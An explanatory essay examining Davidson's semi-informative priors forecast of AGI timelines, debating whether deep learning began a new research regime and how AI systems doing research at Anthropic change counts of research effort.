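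The economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed a draft, complains in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) that readers have to dig through a mathematical paper like this one to find its key assumptions. For example, the assumption that AI research was already growing steadily by 1956 appears in a footnote of the published version. Hanson was also more comfortable using such a simple model to estimate a median date than to estimate the chance of an early arrival. In the basic model, the chance of AGI is highest in the first trial and declines from there. If the true distribution peaked in some later period, the model's largest errors would be in the early part, which includes the years to 2036. Davidson answers more generally that other reasonable distributions, given the same views about AGI's difficulty and future effort, would change the result by less than a factor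 of two, but admits that the argument for this is inconclusive.

Some forecasters may doubt that AGI is possible at all. Davidson finds that an initial 20 percent weight on AGI being impossible lowers the central researcher-year forecast from 7.9 to 5.7 percent. After 64 years of failed attempts, that weight rises to 28 percent. Davidson also considers whether the same method would assign too high a chance to turning lead into gold. The inputs would differ greatly, since alchemists began much earlier, few researchers now work on transmutation and experts consider AGI far more feasible.

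A greater limitation is that the forecast leaves out evidence of progress. Davidson intends it as a starting point that forecasters should adjust for what AI systems can do. In 2021 he thought its near-term probabilities were too high because AI systems at the time fell far short of AGI. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025, the final forecast for 2036 drops from 8.0 to 4.6 percent, partly because fewer years remain. The drop would be the same however much or little AI had advanced over the previous five years.

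Davidson notes that rapid growth in the number of researchers is itself evidence that earlier work made good progress, since people and money tend to follow results. The model counts the extra effort but leaves out what its arrival suggests about how close the goal is, which matters particularly when interpreting a break. A break that followed a scientific success could therefore justify a larger increase in the forecast than the table shows. If fashion or cheap money caused the break, the extra researchers would be much weaker evidence of progress, and the model might even overstate their contribution, since it treats every researcher-year as equally productive.

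Defining trials by researcher-years has a further problem if AI systems do research. Davidson expects the number of AI researchers to level off by 2100, but only if AI does not increase the effective number of researchers. If AI systems do a growing share of the work, counting only human researcher-years gives too few trials. Growth in the number of human researchers could slow while the amount of research, which is the model's actual input, grew faster.

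## Whether growth in effort makes deep learning a new regime

The claim that research effort grew faster after about 2012 is separate from the claim that failures before 2012 are weak evidence about the chance of success now. Davidson defines the start of a regime as a time before which failure is very little evidence about the probability of success afterwards, and that definition does not include the number of researchers.

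Growth in effort and a new regime can each occur without the other. If governments had paid for twice as many expert-systems researchers in 1985, the field would have completed its trials sooner, but earlier failures would have been equally relevant evidence. A new regime can also begin with no extra effort if researchers already in the field switch to a method that works for different reasons.

Such a switch can change a forecast considerably. Suppose that effort in AI as a whole has always grown at a continuous rate of 0.11, and that only work on deep learning is relevant to AGI. Suppose also that deep learning makes up 2 percent of all the work done by 2012, half of the work from then until 2026 and all of it afterwards. If each 1 percent rise in total deep learning work is a trial, about 455 trials have failed by 2026 and another 181 follow by 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/1,300,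 the chance of AGI in that decade is about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent when all work since 1956 counts, even though the field as a whole grows at the same rate in both cases.

A forecaster can also give a new regime partial weight. In his central forecast, Davidson puts 85 percent of the weight on a 1956 start and 15 percent on 2000, while in his high-end forecast he puts 80 percent on 2000. If the later start is moved to 2012, with a break in effort that year, an initial weight of 15 percent on it should have risen to about 20 percent by 2026, because the failure to reach AGI so far is less surprising if attempts before 2012 had no chance. The chance of AGI between 2026 and 2036 is then 9.0 percent, slightly above the 8.4 percent for a 1956 start alone. An initial weight of 80 percent on 2012 raises it to 11.0 percent.

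### The argument from effort data

Davidson does not consider a start in 2012, and the studies that count AI papers and researchers do not propose one. The argument below for a 2012 start is reconstructed from their data.

Most of today's AI researchers probably joined the field after deep learning took over, judging by the growth in new authors on arXiv. The failures of a much smaller group before 2012 may be a poor guide to what so many newcomers can do. Deep learning also displaced much of the earlier work, and the failure of hand-written rules to produce AGI is weak evidence about networks that learn from data. Deep learning has also had little time to fail, since nearly all the work on it is recent.

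Steady growth alone would produce much of this pattern, because a field growing at a continuous rate of 0.11 always has 79 percent of its accumulated work in the latest 14 years. The same would have been true in 1986, when expert systems were the new method and AI conferences drew crowds they would not see again for decades. Someone persuaded by large numbers and a new method would have restarted the count then too. If forecasters restart it every 14 years, their ten-year forecast stays between 7.1 and 7.9 percent forever, no matter how many methods have failed. A restart in 2012 therefore needs a justification that would not apply equally well to every earlier boom.

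The newcomers may also add less than one would expect from their numbers. Klinger and colleagues review economic models in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology, even when society would gain from continued work on alternatives. In one model, too many people pursue the problems that look most rewarding and partly duplicate each other's work, while other unsolved problems get too little attention. Klinger and colleagues also found that the diversity of topics in AI papers on arXiv had stagnated in recent years, although the number of papers was growing very fast. Duplicated work inflates both the number of future trials and the number of failures since 2012, so its net effect on a forecast is smaller than its effect on either count.

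Some deep learning systems also still use methods from the earlier field. Klinger and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and combined deep learning with traditional methods of searching through possible moves. If systems continue to depend on both, work from before 2012 is part of the same enterprise, and its failures should still be given some weight.

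The history of hardware provides a better argument for a late start, and it doesn't depend on the number of researchers. Klinger and colleagues use the term "hardware lottery", from a 2020 paper by Sara Hooker, to describe how an idea's success depends on whether suitable machines, software and data happen to exist. If neural networks disappointed people in the 1980s because computers were too slow, that is weak evidence about how well neural networks work on fast computers. Davidson's start date of 2000 also rests on computing power.

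Growth in computing power also has a sharper break than growth in any count of people. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found that the computation used to train milestone systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards, although only 19 of their systems date from before 2010. Davidson considers the hypothesis that AGI is impossible until developers can afford to run a system with the computing power of a human brain for two weeks, or about 10²¹ operations. Sevilla and colleagues' separate group of very large systems starts at about 4 × 10²¹ operations, in late 2015. The hypothesis would therefore put the start of the regime in the mid-2010s, but Davidson does not literally believe it and uses it only as a rough guide.

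### Whether success brought the researchers

Klinger and colleagues describe a feedback loop. Deep learning happened to suit the available hardware and then attracted large investments, which paid for more data and computing infrastructure and strengthened its position further. Researchers could also have come to deep learning because it was working and there was money to pursue it.

If deep learning's successes caused the faster growth in effort, that growth adds little to the case for a new regime. A forecaster who knows that deep learning greatly improved image and speech recognition has already taken that cause into account. Students and investors respond to better products and higher salaries, and would have done so even if deep learning were no closer to AGI than expert systems had been. Suppose that, after those successes, faster growth in effort was 90 percent likely if deep learning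 is a new regime and 80 percent likely if it is not. Observing the faster growth should then raise a forecaster's belief in a new regime from 50 percent to only 53 percent.

The break in growth would be more informative to Davidson's isolated forecaster, who has no other evidence of progress. Anyone who has seen the results directly would be counting them twice if they also treated the headcount as separate evidence of progress.

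The order of events helps separate the possible causes. The predictions below are reconstructions, with rough dates based on how long people take to respond and train.

| Account | What changes first | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| More researchers produced the breakthrough | Enrolment and author numbers, in the 2000s | Better results, around 2012 |
| The breakthrough drew in researchers | Results, in 2012 | Attendance within a year or two, authors and papers by about 2015, new PhDs from about 2017 |
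| Cheaper computing made the breakthrough possible | Training compute, by about 2010 | Results, then people |
| Existing researchers switched methods | Results, in 2012 | Deep learning's share rises while total effort keeps to its trend |

Several measures rose in the order expected if deep learning's success drew people into the field. NeurIPS attendance began to grow faster around 2013, the number of authors at leading conferences rose from 2015, and the number of new AI PhDs doubled between 2020 and 2024. But growth in training compute had already sped up by about 2010, or by 2012 at the latest, so cheaper computing could have started the sequence.

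Other data suggest an earlier acceleration. The number of authors in the DeepDiveAI dataset began to climb around 2005, and an OECD study found that AI publications had accelerated since the mid-2000s. This growth began too early to be a response to the 2012 ImageNet result, but it did not necessarily cause that result. Three people built the winning program, and they might have gained nothing from thousands of additional researchers working on other methods. Both accounts could be partly right if the field expanded for general reasons in the 2000s and deep learning then added a second wave.

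### AI systems that do research

For most of the field's history, research effort meant work by people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company now delegates a growing share of AI development to its Claude models, which is work that a count of researchers leaves out.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the amount of work led by people stayed the same, the total grew by about a third in six months with no additional staff. But Claude may instead have taken over work that people used to lead, which could raise its share without increasing the total.

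METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and reviewed its internal data, including headcount. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

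The estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and only 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's August report had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

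A speed-up in progress is different from an increase in research effort. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the increase in effort from Anthropic's report that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa assumed that a researcher's output depends on both code and other work:

*Y* = *C*^*β* · *W*^(1 − *β*)

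*C* is the amount of code, *W* is the amount of other work and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If *β* is one half and other work does not change, eight times as much code makes each researcher √8 (about 2.83) times as productive.

That result hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers spend less time coding as AI speeds it up, so an eightfold rise in code implies a very large speed-up per hour and frees a lot of time for other tasks. If code is a good replacement, researchers spend more time coding, which explains part of the rise, and the speed-up per hour is smaller. The two effects nearly cancel over a wide range of assumptions, and the estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

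The quality of the code matters more. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task, with a wide margin of error. Correcting for this, and assuming that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, lowers the estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write fun code that adds little to their research. But AI probably helps with tasks other than coding, which the calculation leaves out. Kwa settles on about 2.5, but notes that others at METR disagree.

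People outside Anthropic report smaller but growing gains. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. They expected a multiple of 2.5 in March 2027. Self-reports like these can be wrong. Kwa recalls a METR study in which software developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

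### Labour and computing power

Adding researchers or making them more productive speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor than the increase in labour, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to *labour*^0.55 × *compute*^0.45. In this model, doubling the labour, whether human or AI, raises the rate of progress by only 46 percent if computing power for research stays the same.

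On this model, Kwa's productivity factor of 2.83 would speed up progress by a factor of 1.77, and labour would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the rate of progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research puts the multiple needed for doubling at around five, and understands a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to imply about eight. Redwood Research strongly doubted Anthropic's earlier estimate that doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain Anthropic was observing.

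Tadepalli also disputes how much of the acceleration METR attributes to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that added computing power produces part of the faster progress. Taking this into account brings AI's share below 50 percent. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that doesn't answer Tadepalli's argument, which concerns the computing power available for research.

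The disagreement affects estimates of how many researcher-years AI adds. If AI caused 80 percent of a doubling in the rate of progress, the model implies that it made Anthropic's research labour 2.7 to 2.9 times as productive. This is close to Kwa's calculation from code, although the two use different baseline periods. If AI caused less than half of the doubling, the model implies that it made the labour at most about twice as productive.

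### Forecasts built on human researcher-years

A forecast that counts only people leaves out this additional labour. The effect on Davidson's model depends on whether the productivity factor stays constant or keeps rising. The table assumes no break in 2012, counts failures from 1956 and uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,300. It also applies the factor to the whole field from 2026, which is generous because Kwa estimated it for only one leading company.

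| Number of people from 2026 | Productivity factor from AI | Trials 2026–2036 | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows at 0.11 | None | 111 | 5.1% |
| Grows at 0.11 | 2.5, constant | 180 | 8.0% |
| Grows at 0.11 | 2.5, doubling every three years | 322 | 13.4% |
| Constant | None | 75 | 3.5% |
| Constant | 2.5, doubling every three years | 248 | 10.7% |

A constant factor raises the level of effort once. It adds many trials at first, but no more than 92 in the long run, because the growth rate of the total eventually returns to that of the headcount. If the factor keeps doubling, the growth rate changes too. In the last two rows, a forecaster who looked only at the headcount would conclude that the field had stopped growing and lower the forecast to 3.5 percent, even though research effort was growing faster than in any row without AI.

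These forecasts would be lower if computing power did not keep up. With the exponents in Greenblatt's model, a constant productivity factor of 2.5 would then have the same effect as a factor of only about 1.7, and the chance of AGI in the second row would be 6.6 percent. The forecasts would be higher if computing power for research grew faster than the number of people. This might happen, since Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year.

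Headcounts are a reasonable measure of effort for the deep learning transition, when AI systems did little or none of the research. For 2026, a forecaster would need at least the number of researchers, how much AI adds to their work, and how much computing power they have for experiments. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish the share of research done by AI and how they divide their computing power. It has released its own figures but, according to Bot Mutiny, dropped a plan for METR to check how it split computing power between capabilities and safety.
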